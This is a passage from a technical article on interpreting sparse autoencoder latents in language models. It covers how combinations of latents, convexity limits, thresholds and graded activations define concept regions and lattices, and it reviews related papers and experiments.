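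The lattice was attractive because it could represent a concept without a dedicated latent, but using only the smallest cover loses this advantage because that cover is the region of one latent. Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise that starts from the smallest cover and adds others one at a time. Each new cover must improve the F1 on the training tokens and leave at least 70 percent of the concept in the intersection. The search considers the 50 smallest covers and stops after ten latents at most. This method can therefore combine latents without including every cover.

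Another drawback of relaxing inclusion is that it is no longer transitive. Suppose 70 of region A's 100 tokens lie in region B, and 700 of B's 1,000 tokens lie in region C. By the 70 percent rule, A is below B and B is below C. But the 70 tokens that A shares with B may all be among the 300 tokens of B that lie outside C, so A and C need not share any tokens. This can't happen in an exact lattice. A family built from relaxed inclusions therefore needs a direct comparison between each member and the parent.

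### When children fall outside their parent's family

How well the parent-based definition works on these SAEs depends strongly on L0. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues selected as the main latent the one whose encoder row best matched the linear classifier's direction for that letter. They counted another latent as a child if at least half of its training tokens started with the letter. They then measured how often the main latent fires when a child does.

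In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents, this happens 41 percent of the time at an L0 of 40, 91 percent at 160 and 99 percent at 640. At an L0 of 40, many children would therefore fail the 70 percent test and drop out of the letter's family. At 640, almost all the children would stay in, but the main latent fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters, so its family would no longer be about one letter. Only the SAE with an L0 of 160 avoids both problems.

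Some latents look like missing children but do not lie below the parent in the lattice. In a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the latent for s misses 682 of the test tokens that start with s. One other latent absorbs 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR". It fires on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56 percent start with s; the rest contain "st" later on, as "RestController" does. The latent responds to "st" anywhere in a token, which is neither broader nor narrower than starting with s. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents across the SAEs, and none lies below the main latent of its letter. A family defined by a parent therefore excludes them all. The revised definition could include one if it and the main latent fire together on some other token.

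### Combining a letter with a space

The best evidence that a joint region can stand in for a missing latent comes from tokens that start with a given letter and have a leading space. A latent that fired on exactly the tokens starting with s would still fit this narrower concept poorly. If half of those tokens had a leading space, its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 about 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues took each letter's main latent and the latent with the best F1 for a leading space. They compared the joint region of the two with the best single latent for the combined concept. The scores are averages over the 26 letters in five of the SAEs.

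| SAE | L0 | Main latent, for the letter alone | Joint region, for letter and space | Best single latent, for letter and space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4k | 40 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Top-K, 65k | 40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Top-K, 65k | 160 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ReLU, 65k | 187 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Top-K, 65k | 640 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In the first four SAEs, the joint region scores 0.53 to 0.71, while the best single latent scores 0.31 to 0.47. In the densest SAE, the joint region scores only slightly higher, 0.20 compared with 0.17. The quality of the letter latent explains much of the variation between SAEs, since the five joint regions rank in the same order as the five main latents. An intersection can only remove tokens, and intersecting with a space latent removes those without a space but not the many that have a space and start with the wrong letter.

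This result supports the claim that a family member doesn't need its own latent. "Starts with s and has a leading space" is a narrower concept below the s latent, and two latents together represent it better than any single latent does. The result is weaker evidence that families group related meanings, because a letter and a space qualify as a family under the revised definition by occurring on the same tokens, although few people would call them related. The result doesn't establish whether the meets of arbitrary latents have a recognisable meaning.

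The gain is also less general than the results from the five SAEs suggest. Zhang and colleagues then combined each letter with either a leading space or a capital first letter in all 36 SAEs, which gives 1,872 cases. This time they used the smallest cover for each concept. The joint region reached an F1 above 0.7 in 7.3 percent of cases, and adding more latents raised this to 11.7 percent. No single latent reached an F1 above 0.7. But the median F1 was 0.24 for the two smallest covers combined and 0.25 for the best single latent, so in a typical case combining them didn't help.

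The difference again depends on how good the two combined nodes are. Across these cases, the F1 of the joint region has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the F1 of the weaker node. Many of the 36 SAEs have no good latent for a letter. In the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, for example, even a group of latents chosen for a letter fires on only 9 to 70 percent of that letter's tokens. Leading spaces and capital letters combine better with each other. Their joint region scores above 0.7 in 36 percent of the SAEs, and the best single latent never does.

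## Which concepts a combination of features can isolate

Combining latents helped in some of the Gemma-2-2B SAEs, but typically it did not. A combination can succeed only if suitable boundaries exist in activation space and training has put them in the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues worked out exactly when such boundaries exist for ReLU SAEs.

### Flat boundaries make convex regions

A ReLU latent fires wherever its score is positive, and the score changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Suppose a latent scores 3 on one input and 1 on another. At every point between the two activation vectors, the score is between 1 and 3, so the latent fires at all of those points.

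A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region where a ReLU latent fires is convex, and so is the region where several latents all fire, because latents that all fire at both ends of a line all fire along it. A combination of ReLU latents therefore can't fire on two inputs without also firing on any input directly between them.

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A joint region that contains every example of a concept must contain the whole hull of those examples, including any other inputs that lie inside it.

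### When one latent is enough

Let $C$ be the inputs that belong to a concept and $D$ all the other inputs in the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that $C$ is bounded and includes its own edge, and that the boundaries can go anywhere. A single latent can then fire on all of $C$ and none of $D$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{conv}(D)} = \varnothing.$$

A group of latents can have a joint region that contains all of $C$ and none of $D$ exactly when

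$$\mathrm{conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

Here conv is the convex hull, and the bar adds a set's edge points, which makes no difference for a finite list of inputs. A single boundary has to keep all of $D$ on the same side, so the hull of $D$ matters. For a group, only the points of $D$ themselves matter, because each latent can exclude a different part of $D$.

In one example, five round clusters lie in a plane, each with a radius of 2 and the same number of points. One is at the centre, and the other four are centred 5 units to its north, south, east and west. A rubber band around the outer four would also enclose the central one, so no single latent can isolate it. A latent that fires on all of the central cluster also fires on all of at least two outer ones, so its precision is at most 1/3 and its F1 at most 0.5.

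Four latents together can isolate the central cluster. One fires on everything south of a line 2.5 units north of the centre, which excludes only the northern cluster. The other three do the same for the south, east and west. Each latent fires on four of the five clusters, so it looks mixed on its own, with an F1 of 0.4 for the central cluster. All four fire together only within a square that contains the central cluster and no others.

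The proof for one latent starts from the closest pair of points in the two hulls. The boundary goes halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. If the concept's hull crossed this boundary, moving from its closest point towards the part that crossed would lead nearer to the other hull, so the pair would not have been the closest. Conversely, if the hulls share a point, no boundary can separate them. That point is a weighted average of concept inputs, so its score would have to be positive, but it is also a weighted average of other inputs, so its score could not be positive. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) uses the same closest-pair argument for finite sets of points.

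The proof for several latents applies this argument to one unwanted point at a time. For each point of $D$ outside the concept's hull, some boundary separates it from the hull, so a finite data set needs at most one latent per unwanted point. If $D$ is infinite, each boundary also excludes the points near its unwanted point, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover $D$. The converse holds because the joint region is convex, so if it contains the concept, it also contains any unwanted point inside the concept's hull.

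Researchers who study classification knew the condition for several boundaries long before SAEs existed. Astorino (2002), in *Polyhedral Separability through Successive LP*, used it to separate two finite sets of points with a convex polyhedron, and Astorino (2020) notes that the two sets are not interchangeable. Finding a small group of boundaries is much harder than knowing that one exists. *Learning convex polyhedra with margin* (2018) proves that finding the smallest group is NP-hard, and that finding even a rough approximation is also NP-hard. The difficulty is different with an SAE, because its boundaries are already fixed and the analyst can only choose among them.

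To check the condition for a group of latents, it is enough to compare the concept with every other concept, one at a time. These comparisons aren't enough for a single latent. In the five-cluster example, a single line can separate the centre from any one neighbour, but not from all four at once.

### Concepts with gaps or holes

If the four outer clusters form one concept and the central cluster is everything else, the concept's convex hull contains the central cluster, so no group of ReLU latents, however large, can isolate the concept. Combining latents with "or" would solve this, since each outer cluster takes only one latent to isolate, but a joint region combines latents only with "and".

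The days of the week form a ring in GPT2-Small. A joint region that covers both the ring and its hole would still separate the days from everything else if no other input fell in the hole. Zhang and colleagues call this "separation", and it counts errors only on the data. They use "approximation" for a stricter standard that also counts errors in the empty parts of activation space, where a future input might land. Joint regions can approximate a concept to any accuracy exactly when the concept is convex, apart from a part with zero weight in the error measure. They can't approximate the ring of days this closely because every joint region that contains the ring also contains the hole.

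The number of latents needed for a convex concept depends on how rounded it is. A square around a disc has 27 percent more area than the disc, a regular octagon has 5.5 percent more, and a regular 16-sided polygon has 1.3 percent more. Every side is one latent's boundary, so each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter or less. For a concept in $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is at least 2, and a large enough number $m$ of latents, Zhang and colleagues derive the bound

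$$\text{error} \le \nu(C \,\triangle\, K) + A\,m^{-2/(r-1)}.$$

Here $K$ is a smooth, rounded convex shape used in place of the concept $C$, and $\nu(C \,\triangle\, K)$ is the weight of the region where $C$ and $K$ differ. Adding latents can't reduce this weight. The constant $A$ depends on $K$, the dimension and the weighting $\nu$.

The other term shrinks quickly in a plane, where $r = 2$ gives $m^{-2}$, but very slowly in higher dimensions. Halving it takes about 11 times as many latents in 8 dimensions and about 180 times as many in 16. This bound is for rounded shapes, so it doesn't apply to a concept with flat sides, which may need only a few latents in any number of dimensions.

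In tests on artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, boundaries that Zhang and colleagues placed by hand reduced the error at least as fast as the bound predicts. Trained SAEs also improved quickly at first but then levelled off. On a set of overlapping concepts, the best trained ReLU SAE reached an error of 0.0235 and stopped improving after three or four latents, while hand-placed boundaries reached 0.0142, which shows that better boundaries existed than the ones the SAE learned.

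The experiments also included artificial points outside all the concepts to test whether the selected regions excluded empty space. When these points made up 20 percent of the total weight, the regions included about 1 percent of them on the overlapping data, 2.2 percent on image data and 0.6 percent on review data. On the overlapping data, however, raising their weight to 80 percent increased the error on real points from 0.0235 to 0.0429. For the images and reviews, the artificial points lie in random directions and may be easier to exclude than a real input that resembles the concept.

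### Counting the available combinations

If every concept needs its own latent, a dictionary can represent at most as many concepts as it has latents. Combinations raise this limit. Suppose each concept has its own set of at most $k_c$ latents, chosen from $d$. The number of concepts is then at most

$$\sum_{r=1}^{\min(k_c,\,d)} \binom{d}{r}.$$

Taken singly or in pairs, 100 latents give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 descriptions. Allowing groups of three raises the total to 166,750. Describing a million concepts with single latents and pairs takes at least 1,414 latents.

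This limit is necessary because two concepts with the same set of latents would have the same joint region and be indistinguishable. It is not sufficient because it counts every possible set of latents, including those whose joint region is empty or matches another set's. The five latents in the eight-word table form 15 sets of one or two latents. Three of the pairs share no word, and several others pick out the same words as another set. For example, animal and canine together pick out the same words as canine alone. Only eight different non-empty groups of words remain. In a Top-K SAE, any set of more than $k$ latents has an empty joint region because no input can activate them all.

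### Joint regions on clusters, photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues measured how much combining latents helps in practice. For each concept, they ranked latents by their individual F1, intersected the regions of the best two, three and so on, and recorded which group size scored highest. For the first data set, eight separate clusters in a plane, they report the best of ten training runs because the theorems are about what is possible. A typical run can do considerably worse.

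| Concept | SAE | Best single latent (F1) | Best joint region (F1) | Latents in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU, L0 of 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | Top-K, L0 of 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Outlying cluster | ReLU, L0 of 9 | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Photographs of tench | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| Sentences from 1-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

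As the theorems predict, no single boundary can isolate the surrounded cluster, and a group of mixed latents does far better than any of its members. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same limit for single latents in an earlier experiment, reported in *Projecting Assumptions*. They trained SAEs on clusters in a plane, only some of which a single straight line could separate from the rest. The best ReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but stayed below 0.5 on an inseparable one. They solved this by changing the encoder so that latents respond to distance from a learned point. A single latent of this kind reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters.

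A single latent can isolate the outlying cluster perfectly, and in some of the SAEs one does. The SAE in the table needed three latents to make up for a poorly placed boundary. The number of latents in a group therefore doesn't show whether the concept is geometrically complicated or the dictionary represents it badly.

The photographs come from the ten classes of Imagenette, and an image model called DINOv3 converted them into activation vectors. The review data are sentences from Yelp, which an OpenAI model embedded. Each sentence is labelled with the star rating of the whole review. Tench (a kind of fish) and 1-star reviews were the easiest concepts in their respective data sets for a linear classifier to separate from the rest. Combining latents helped a lot with tench but only a little with 1-star sentences. The labels may be part of the reason, since a 1-star review can contain neutral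 sentences or compliments.

Of the 15 concepts (ten image classes and five star ratings), 13 reached their best ReLU score with several latents, but 12 reached their best overall score with a single Top-K latent. The Top-K result is more surprising than the ReLU result, because the search allowed groups of 1 to 20 latents, and 19 of those 20 sizes include several latents. It comes from a difference in how ReLU and Top-K latents fire.

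A Top-K latent fires only if its score is positive and among the $k$ highest, so the region where it fires need not be convex. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input value $x$, $k = 2$ and three latents, whose scores are 1, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. At $x = 0$, the second and third latents both score 2, so the first does not fire. At $x = 2$ or $x = -2$, one of them scores 4 and the other 0, so the first latent fires. Its region therefore has a gap around $x = 0$, which no group of ReLU latents could produce.

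Competition can improve a Top-K latent's region by removing unwanted inputs, or damage it by removing examples of the concept. When it helps, the latent benefits from boundaries that depend on many other latents. You can't reproduce its region from its own encoder row and bias alone, so an explanation of what makes it fire has to include those other latents, even though it may look like it represents the concept by itself.

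Even the best combinations don't use all the information in the activation vectors. On Imagenette, a linear classifier trained with the class labels reaches an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best Top-K combinations and 0.752 for the best ReLU ones. The comparison favors the classifier, which can fit its boundary to the labels and was scored on its own training data. The gap is still large, which suggests that the missing boundaries are due more to the dictionary than to the concepts.

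One test of combination removed tench from the SAEs' training data. A single Top-K latent reached an F1 of 0.98 for tench when the SAEs had seen it, and the best group of latents reached 0.80 when they hadn't. For ReLU SAEs, the F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). Latents learned from other classes could thus pick out most tench with few mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues held out only tench, which is the most favourable choice because it is the easiest class to separate.

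### Why another latent can lower the score

Each added latent removes some unwanted inputs and usually some examples of the concept too, and F1 depends on the balance:

$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{\text{unwanted inputs kept} + \text{concept inputs lost}}{\text{size of concept} + \text{size of region}}.$$

Suppose a concept appears in 100 inputs. One latent fires on 90 of them and on 60 other inputs, for an F1 of 0.72. Requiring a second latent to fire too leaves 80 of the concept's inputs and 10 others, which raises F1 to 0.84. Requiring a third leaves 65 and 5, and F1 falls to 0.76 because the third latent excludes 15 correct inputs to remove only five incorrect ones.

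The group size at this peak depends mostly on L0. In very sparse SAEs, each latent tends to cover a different part of a concept, so the score usually drops as soon as a second latent is added. At intermediate L0, the score often rises and then drops. In dense SAEs, the latents are broad and overlap heavily, so many may be needed to exclude the unwanted inputs. Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 between L0 and the best group size on the image and review data.

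Width matters less consistently. Among ReLU SAEs with a similar L0, wider ones tended to need fewer latents, with a rank correlation of −0.68 on images and −0.40 on reviews. For Top-K SAEs, width explained almost none of the variation. By the counting bound, a wider dictionary allows many more combinations, but they help only if the boundaries are in the right places.

The best group size also depends on the search method. On the artificial data, Zhang and colleagues compared their ranking method with a search through every group. Both reached nearly the same top scores, but the ranking method needed more latents to do so. The seven latents for the surrounded cluster may therefore be more than the concept needs.

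### Hierarchies without any in the labels

One concept's joint region can contain another concept's inputs even when the first concept is not broader in meaning, and an experiment on artificial data shows why. Zhang and colleagues made 12 partly overlapping clusters in a plane, some near the centre and others further out. None was a subtype of another. For each cluster, they took every latent that fired on all of its training points and examined the joint region of those latents.

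The clusters still appeared to form a hierarchy. On average, the region for an inner cluster contained 92 to 95 percent of the neighbouring cluster further out, while the region for an outer cluster contained only 70 to 73 percent of its inner neighbour. An analyst who knew only the activations could easily have labelled the inner clusters as parents and the outer ones as children.

The shape of ReLU regions may explain the difference. A half-space extends without limit, so a latent that points outward and covers an inner cluster usually also covers whatever lies behind it. A latent for the outer cluster can exclude the inner one by having its boundary between the two. If so, the direction of the apparent hierarchy reflects distance from the centre, not meaning. The difference also depends on the threshold. Under the 70 percent inclusion rule that Zhang and colleagues use on Gemma-2-2B, the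 average figures would count as inclusion in both directions, and the two clusters would look like the same concept.

The latents for these accidental parents are also the easiest to mislabel. Zhang and colleagues chose the best group of latents for each cluster, then checked which cluster that group's region matched best. For parent clusters, whose regions contained another whole cluster, the best match was a different cluster in 83 percent of cases for ReLU SAEs and 80 percent for Top-K SAEs. For child clusters, this happened in less than 5 percent of cases.

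Latents have little room to point in different directions in two dimensions, so the effect may be weaker in a real model. In Gemma-2-2B, the encoder rows of parents and children are nearly perpendicular, which rules out one geometric cause of their nesting. But treating nested regions as a hierarchy of meanings still requires separate evidence, such as descriptions that hold up on new inputs.

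## Using the strength of activation instead of on and off

A cross in a formal context records that a latent fired, but not how strongly. Suppose the cat and pet latents have these activations on three of the eight words.

| | cat | pet |
|---|---|---|
| tabby | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| tiger | 0.8 | 0 |
| jaguar | 0.4 | 0 |

The cat latent fires most weakly on "jaguar", which is ambiguous. With the cut-off at zero that Zhang and colleagues use, "tiger" and "jaguar" have identical rows here. If a cross required an activation of at least 0.5, the rows would differ, but "jaguar" would no longer count as a cat. A single cut-off can't show both that the latent fires on "jaguar" and that it fires more weakly than on "tiger".

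### Several thresholds for one latent

The standard way to handle a graded column in formal concept analysis is scaling, which replaces it with several yes-or-no columns. The cat latent could become three columns, for activations of at least 0.4, at least 0.8 and at least 0.9. Interordinal scaling also adds an "at most" column for every value, so two columns together can mark off any range. The choice of columns changes which groups of words get a node.

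| Columns | Groups with a node | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fires or not | all three; tabby | 2 |
| "At least" | all three; tabby and tiger; tabby | 3 |
| "At least" and "at most" | all three; tabby and tiger; tiger and jaguar; each word alone; none | 7 |

Three words have only eight subsets. With both kinds of column, nearly every subset has a node, so the lattice hardly generalises any more.

Interordinal scaling also makes the table wide, because it needs two columns per distinct value. These two latents need ten columns. A real latent may take a different value on every token, so one that fires on 1,000 tokens could need about 2,000 columns. Analysts can round activations to a few levels, but the data don't determine where the levels begin and end, so analysts have to choose.

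### The smallest box around a group

Pattern structures, which Bernhard Ganter and Sergei Kuznetsov introduced in 2001, do without the extra columns. Kaytoue, Kuznetsov and Napoli (2011), in *Revisiting Numerical Pattern Mining with Formal Concept Analysis*, apply them to tables of numbers. They describe a group of inputs $A$ by the smallest value interval per latent that contains the whole group:

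$$\mathrm{box}(A) = \Big(\big[\min_{x \in A} a_i(x),\ \max_{x \in A} a_i(x)\big]\Big)_{i = 1, \dots, d}.$$

The closure of $A$ is the set of all inputs inside this box. If the box contains no inputs from outside $A$, the group is closed and gets a node.

For "tabby" and "tiger", the activation intervals are 0.8 to 0.9 for cat and 0 to 0.7 for pet. "Jaguar" has a cat activation of 0.4, which is outside the cat interval, so "tabby" and "tiger" form a closed group. For "tabby" and "jaguar", the cat interval is 0.4 to 0.9 and the pet interval is again 0 to 0.7. "Tiger", with 0.8 for cat and 0 for pet, falls inside both intervals. The closure of "tabby" and "jaguar" is therefore all three words, and no node contains those two without "tiger".

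Adding an input can only widen the box. The entries in the table can also be intervals. *Fast Generation of Best Interval Patterns for Nonmonotonic Constraints* (2015) treats such an entry as an uncertain value, which would suit a word whose activation varies from sentence to sentence.

Boxes can separate inputs that crosses can't. For example, "truck" and "bus" have identical crosses, but boxes could separate them if the vehicle latent fired at 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other. A box can also require a latent to be inactive. An interval from 0 to 0 for the animal latent would give "truck" and "bus" the joint node that the yes-or-no lattice lacks. But boxes are still subject to the convexity limit of ReLU latents. An upper limit on an activation only adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so a box can't represent a concept with a hole in it.

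Interordinal scaling and boxes produce the same closed groups, and hence the same lattice, but the work needed to find them differs. In an example from Kaytoue and colleagues with five objects and three numerical attributes, there are 360 possible boxes. The scaled table has 20 columns and 31,487 combinations of columns that at least one object satisfies. The number is this high because many combinations are redundant, since "at most 5" already implies "at most 6". On a real data set in which every value was different, Kaytoue and colleagues found all 82 million closed boxes in about nine minutes, while an established algorithm took nearly two hours on the scaled table. When they kept only boxes containing at least 80 percent of the objects, the number fell to about 347,000, and using the scaled table was faster.

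With thousands of latents, I expect size to be a smaller problem than closure carrying little information, because almost any group would be closed. A third input lies in the box of two others only if its activation on every latent is between theirs or equal to one of them. If a latent's three activations all differ and are equally likely to come in any order, the third is between the other two a third of the time. For ten such latents that are independent, the chance that this holds for all of them is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000. The chance is higher for sparse latents, because a latent that is zero on all three inputs doesn't exclude the third. Still, an activation of 0.01 on a latent that is zero for the rest of the group is enough to exclude an input. A usable version would have to restrict the box to a few latents or ignore small differences, and either choice reintroduces an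 arbitrary threshold.

### What a whole network loses

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, measured the loss directly. For each image classifier they studied, they built two tables describing the neurons in the last hidden layer. One has a row of neuron activations for each image, and the other has a row for each class with the weights that connect the neurons to it. Together, the tables make up a conceptual view.

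The two tables have the same columns, so images and classes can be compared as points in one space. Hirth and Hanika assigned each image to the class whose row was nearest and counted how often this matched the network's own answer. On 100,000 ImageNet images, the two matched more than 93 percent of the time for 22 of the 24 networks. The lowest rate was 57.5 percent, for MobileNetV1, a compact network. The graded tables therefore preserve most of what these classifiers do.

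Next they replaced each number with one of two labels, "above the threshold" or "at or below the threshold", and repeated the test.

| Network | Activation function | Match, graded | Match, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNetB7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

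Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that allows slightly negative values. In all 24 networks, each class still had its own pattern of crosses, which could in principle be used to tell the classes apart, but the distances between rows no longer meant much. Hirth and Hanika attribute the ReLU results to the absence of negative activations, which makes it hard to say what should count as "below". I think an SAE latent is an easier case because it is inactive on most inputs and zero is a natural threshold.

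They also trained small networks with different activation functions on photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. With 16 neurons and Tanh, whose values run from −1 to 1, thresholding at zero lowered the match from 98.3 to 94.3 percent. With ReLU, it fell from 99.7 to 79.9 percent. Thresholds based on means, medians or fitted distributions did no better than zero. The information lost in a yes-or-no table therefore depends heavily on the activation function, a design choice unrelated to the concepts.

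Thresholding helped in one comparison. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached at most 1.8 percent accuracy on the graded tables of five fruit classifiers, but 86 to 98 percent when thresholding replaced the grades with crosses. This is odd because a decision tree chooses its own thresholds, so the failure may come from the different scales of weights and activations rather than from the grades themselves.

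The lattices were big even for tiny layers. They had between about 126,000 and 134,000 nodes with 16 neurons, and between 3.2 and 3.8 million with 32. Without the "at or below" columns, which let a node require a neuron to be silent, the lattices were roughly 20 times smaller, with between 5,200 and 6,600 nodes for 16 neurons and between 151,000 and 198,000 for 32.

### Lattices from labelled directions

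Hirth and Hanika applied thresholds to the activations of the network's existing neurons. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, instead starts from attributes that people would recognise, such as "can fly", and looks for a direction in the model's embeddings for each. Xiong hypothesises that these directions, each with a threshold, give language models an implicit concept lattice.

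For each attribute $m$, Xiong takes words with and without it and computes the direction $\ell_m$ that best separates the two sets. The threshold $\tau_m$ lies halfway between their average positions along that direction. If words for things that can fly average 0.6 and the others average −0.2, the threshold is 0.2. A word with embedding $v$ then has the attribute to a degree

$$P(m) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(v \cdot \ell_m - \tau_m)\big),$$

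where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets its steepness. To get a table of crosses, one picks a confidence level δ and marks every pair with $P(m) \ge \delta$. This is the same as requiring

$$v \cdot \ell_m \ \ge\ \tau_m + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

so raising δ moves every threshold up by the same amount and removes crosses. Each choice of δ can give a different lattice.

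The paper proves that the result is always a complete lattice. The proof applies to any table of crosses, even one filled in at random, so only the experiments can show whether language models contain a meaningful lattice.

The experiments use five domains from WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of other concepts. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and decided which words have them. Xiong then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B could be used to recover GPT-4o's decisions and to predict whether one concept is a kind of another.

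| Domain | Words | Attributes | F1, attributes | F1, "is a kind of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.57–0.71 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62–0.76 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.62–0.68 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.61–0.70 |

Random directions score about 0.5 or less on both tasks. A simpler baseline built from average embeddings scores 0.50 to 0.68 on attributes, so the thresholded directions recover a good deal. They are less convincing on hierarchy, where the baseline scores higher for plants in Mistral-7B (0.61 to 0.57). Larger Llama models do better, mostly on the abstract domains.

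The hierarchy test also uses graded profiles instead of the crosses. It measures how strongly one concept has the attributes that are prominent in the other. The test supports the claim that strengths contain information about hierarchy more than it supports the yes-or-no lattice in the theorem.

I am more doubtful about the meets and joins. The exact meet of cats and pets has the latents animal, cat and pet. Xiong's graded meet takes the *smaller* of the two values for each attribute, which would keep only animal, as one would expect from a join. The examples of meets also look strange. The listed meet of "horse" and "zebra" includes "pony" and "stallion", but a pony is not a zebra. The joins make more sense, with "predator" and "canine" for "dog" and "wolf". On 200 pairs of concepts per domain, the method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did, but it is hard to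 tell which lattice operation that ranking tests.

An earlier construction uses only the model's outputs. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) gave BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___" with one blank filled in, and read off the probability of each candidate for the other. They combined the results from three wordings of each sentence, took logarithms, rescaled the whole table to run from 0 to 1, and put a cross wherever the value exceeded a threshold.

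This worked well for the official languages of countries and regions, where the best version ranked a correct answer first 75 percent of the time, but it did so only about 8 percent of the time for the behaviour of animals. The language lattice contained a node for places where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium, although nobody had defined that category in advance. A threshold of about 0.6 gave the best lattices, and higher ones did little harm. But using one threshold for the whole table may favour common words, which a language model gives a high probability in almost any sentence. The table also records only what BERT predicts, so it can't show which neurons or latents belong together.

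### Different meanings at different strengths

If strength matters, a single unit may mean one thing when it fires weakly and another when it fires strongly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for this in the neurons of language models. For each neuron and each labelled concept, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation on inputs with that concept. The concept's range is

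$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\,\sigma],$$

which covers nearly 99 percent of a normal distribution. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B shows the idea. On news stories, its middle range goes with technology, activations near the top mix in business (subscription plans, stock exchanges), and those near the bottom mix in sport and world news.

To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues set neurons to zero, either always or only when their activation fell within the range for one target class. An ideal intervention would ruin the model's accuracy on that class without changing its accuracy on the others. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

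| Model and task | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, article types | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, article types | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

In GPT-2, which was fine-tuned for each task, the ranges damage the target almost as much and everything else far less. In Llama, which was only prompted, the ranges still severely damage the other classes, so "minimal overlap" is too strong a description of that result.

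The width of the ranges probably explains part of it. If two concepts have the same spread, their means must be more than five standard deviations apart for their ranges not to touch. If the means are two standard deviations apart, one concept's range contains about 69 percent of the other's activations. Haider and colleagues found clear separation mainly in the neurons most active for a concept, and heavy overlap in the rest. They tried several widths and chose 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean, because wider ranges damaged the other classes without affecting the target much more. They also report that masking ranges of SAE latents causes less collateral damage than masking whole latents.

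*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) uses a clustering algorithm to divide a neuron's activations into ranges, then searches for a logical formula of concepts that fits each range. This covers the weaker activations that explanations based on the strongest examples leave out. The analyst chooses the number of clusters but no longer has to choose the cut-offs. The search requires data labelled for every concept it uses.

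Grouping could treat each range of a latent's activation as a separate latent. The cat latent at 0.8 and above would belong with other animals, while near 0.4 it might belong with ambiguous words. Five ranges per latent would turn a dictionary of 4,000 latents into a table with 20,000 columns, so the lattice could become much larger.

### Learning the regions directly

All these methods begin with a unit or a direction and cut it into pieces. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, skip that step and learn regions from the activation vectors themselves. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that treats the vectors as a collection of overlapping, roughly ellipsoidal clouds:

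$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_k,\ W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi\big).$$

Cloud $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the data. The matrix $W_k$ contains ten directions in which the cloud's members mostly vary, and Ψ is leftover noise. The model describes an activation vector by the cloud it most likely belongs to and its offset from that cloud's centre, so it keeps the vector's graded position within the cloud.

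Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activation vectors for each mixture. Some clouds cover narrow regions, such as one for the word "National", while others cover broad ones, such as one for film genres, where the offset separates fantasy from detective stories. With more clouds, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow while Llama's stayed mostly broad.

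Here, a family of related features is a group of regions that lie close together in activation space. For example, regions for happiness and surprise are neighbours and jointly cover emotions. The researchers took 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 and asked a language model whether each one's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61 percent of the regions, all three did for 20 percent, and none did for the remaining 39 percent.

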